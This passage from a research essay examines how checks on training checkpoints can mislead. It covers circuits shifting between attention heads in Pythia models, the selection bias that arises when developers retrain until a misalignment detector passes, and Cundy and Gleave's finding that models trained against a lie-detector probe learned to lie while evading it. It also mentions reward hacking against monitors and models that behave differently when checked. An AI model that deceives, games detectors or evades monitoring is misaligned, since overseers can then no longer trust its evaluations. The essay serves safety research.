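Tigges and colleagues found a milder version of this in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. One attention head began copying the correct name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens of training, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In another case, a head that continued sequences, such as "Thursday" followed by "Friday", lost this function late in training as a different head took it over. Performance remained stable because other parts of the network compensated.

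The team then tested whether the algorithm for the names task had survived these swaps. At each checkpoint they examined, they disabled the heads responsible for one step and calculated

importance of the heads = effect of disabling them ÷ effect of disabling everything that could supply that step

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that selected the output name. They did not shift dramatically after the circuit formed. A claim about the algorithm would therefore have held, but monitoring one particular head could have suggested that the mechanism had disappeared.

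Yin and Steinhardt describe a deeper change, in which attention heads switch from one function to another. They examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, and accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened for the rest of training. Many of these had started as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

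Suppose that, according to a training story, a model learns tasks from examples by completing repeated patterns. A check at step 5,000 would find strong induction heads and rising accuracy, which match the story. The story might have been true at that step, but it would be false of a larger model at the end of training, when function-vector heads would account for most of the ability to learn from examples.

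The evidence that the early explanation was ever true is weaker than the evidence that it later became false. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from finished models, so they inferred the early role of induction heads from timing. They suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to the more powerful function-vector mechanism. They also consider that the heads may combine both functions and only seem to lose their induction behaviour because their attention becomes more varied. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that function-vector heads with little induction behaviour are important too. The stepping-stone explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

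Checkpoint evidence also depends on the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score compares the loss early and late in a passage, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected Olsson's score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Researchers call both measures in-context learning, but the two depend on different heads. Anyone making a claim about training has to specify the measure, because the same checkpoints could support the claim on one measure and contradict it on the other.

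The same thing could happen to a safety property. For example, a model might at first refuse dangerous requests because it recognises the harm they could do. If later training rewards fast refusals, the model could come to rely on suspicious words instead. Its refusal rate on the standard test would stay at 99%, but it would help with any dangerous request that avoided those words. To catch this, researchers would have to repeat both the refusal test and the test of the mechanism at every later stage. They would also need to look for the mechanism throughout the network, because it may have moved to other heads or its features may have changed direction.

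### What a pass is worth after failed checks

A pass is also weaker evidence if developers keep retraining until they get one, and how much weaker depends on how they respond to each failure. The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines developers with many training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If they use the test only to screen trained models, discarding those that fail and keeping the first that passes, the model they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned.

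Suppose developers train the model to pass the test. If every misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny adjustment to pass, training will probably make that adjustment and leave the misalignment in place. The resulting model's chance of being aligned then stays at about 10%. The essay concludes that developers should use such a test to choose between finished models but not as a training objective.

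One commenter objected that the training ideas may not succeed or fail independently, since many of them will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. Earlier failures then matter even if developers never train on the test, because they suggest that alignment is hard.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A training method is equally likely to be good or poor. A good method produces the intended mechanism in 80% of runs, and a poor one produces it in 10%. A check passes 90% of models that have the mechanism and 20% of those that don't. The table gives the chance that a passing model has the mechanism.

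| What an evaluator knows | Chance that the model has the mechanism |
|---|---|
| The developer made one run, and it passed | 79% |
| The developer allowed up to five runs and stopped at the first pass, but won't say how many failed | 68% |
| Four runs failed and the fifth passed | 35% |

The four failures make it very likely that the method is poor, and two-thirds of the models that pass after poor training lack the mechanism. Reporting only the successful run may lead evaluators to put the probability that the model has the mechanism at 79%, when it should be 35%. Evaluators therefore need a record of every run, including the abandoned ones.

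Developers who see a failed check are likely to change the data or the grader before they try again. Each change may improve the model or may just make it better at passing the check. This process falls somewhere between choosing among independent models and training directly on the test.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied what happens when a probe influences training. The main experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a probe that classified answers as truthful or deceptive. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1. This scoring was meant to simulate human raters who prefer lies they don't notice.

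If the probe catches a share t of all lies, a lie chosen at random earns an average of

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

Honesty therefore earns more points on average than random lying once the probe catches more than a third of lies. But if a model learns which lies escape detection, it can earn 2 points each time it tells one.

The results fit this reasoning. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own answers, some models lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the probe. Others became honest, either because the probe caught enough lies or because a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When the model learned from a fixed set of answers, which gave it less opportunity to explore, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

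The probe read the original model's activations even when it was judging answers from the trained models, so those models must have evaded it through what they wrote. Cundy and Gleave note that the probe relied partly on the form of an answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to rearrange its own activations to escape a probe that reads them directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns that training against a monitor could produce evasive behaviour, and says researchers still have a limited understanding of how to use monitors in training. It provides three environments in which a small model learns to cheat, so researchers can compare approaches.

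*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on validation, argues that training and testing are harder to separate than the essay suggests, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. Some of these measures may do more good in training than in testing, but developers need others they haven't trained on to tell whether the model is aligned. A checkpoint test therefore needs at least one check that isn't used in the reward or in any decision to change or restart the run.

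A model that detects the checks might behave differently during them, so the measurements might not reflect how it normally works.

### Reasons to check anyway

Defenders of checkpoint tests can accept most of these limits and still point out that a failed prediction is often more informative than a successful one. Many rival explanations may predict the same success, but if a prediction the rationale requires fails, that counts against the rationale whichever rival is true. No number of shorter runs could have established that in-context learning always persists, but Singh and Chan's team needed only two seeds in each setting to refute that assumption.

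Refuting a rationale doesn't prove the model is misaligned, because the model may have acquired a safe mechanism in some other way. But developers can no longer cite that rationale as a reason to trust the model. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts prepare a risk case, which sets out how a system could fail, for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Those experts would be well suited to choose the checkpoint predictions most likely to fail.

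Combining different checks catches more misaligned models if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of misaligned models. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of misaligned models will pass all three. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a test set that leaves out the dangerous situation, about 10% will pass all three. Adding more probes trained on the same examples would do little to reduce that figure. A behavioural test with new inputs or a forked run would help more, because it is less likely to miss the same models as the probes.

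Checks during a run also give developers time to act. If a bad habit forms 40% of the way through training and developers discover it at 50%, they can return to a checkpoint from just before it formed and lose about 10% of the run. If they discover it only at the end, they lose about 60% by returning to the same checkpoint.

Developers may still hesitate to stop an expensive run over a probe reading. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone probably won't persuade people to take strong and costly action. It accepts that such evidence is still useful, because some people at an AI company may find it convincing and change their plans, and researchers can use the detector to study ways of removing the misalignment. Researchers can also use an internal warning to choose which checkpoints to examine for bad behaviour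 that others would recognise.

If developers then change the training and the warning disappears, they face the selection problem again. A clean result from the probe that prompted the change is now weak evidence that the change worked, so they need to confirm it with a check they have kept in reserve.
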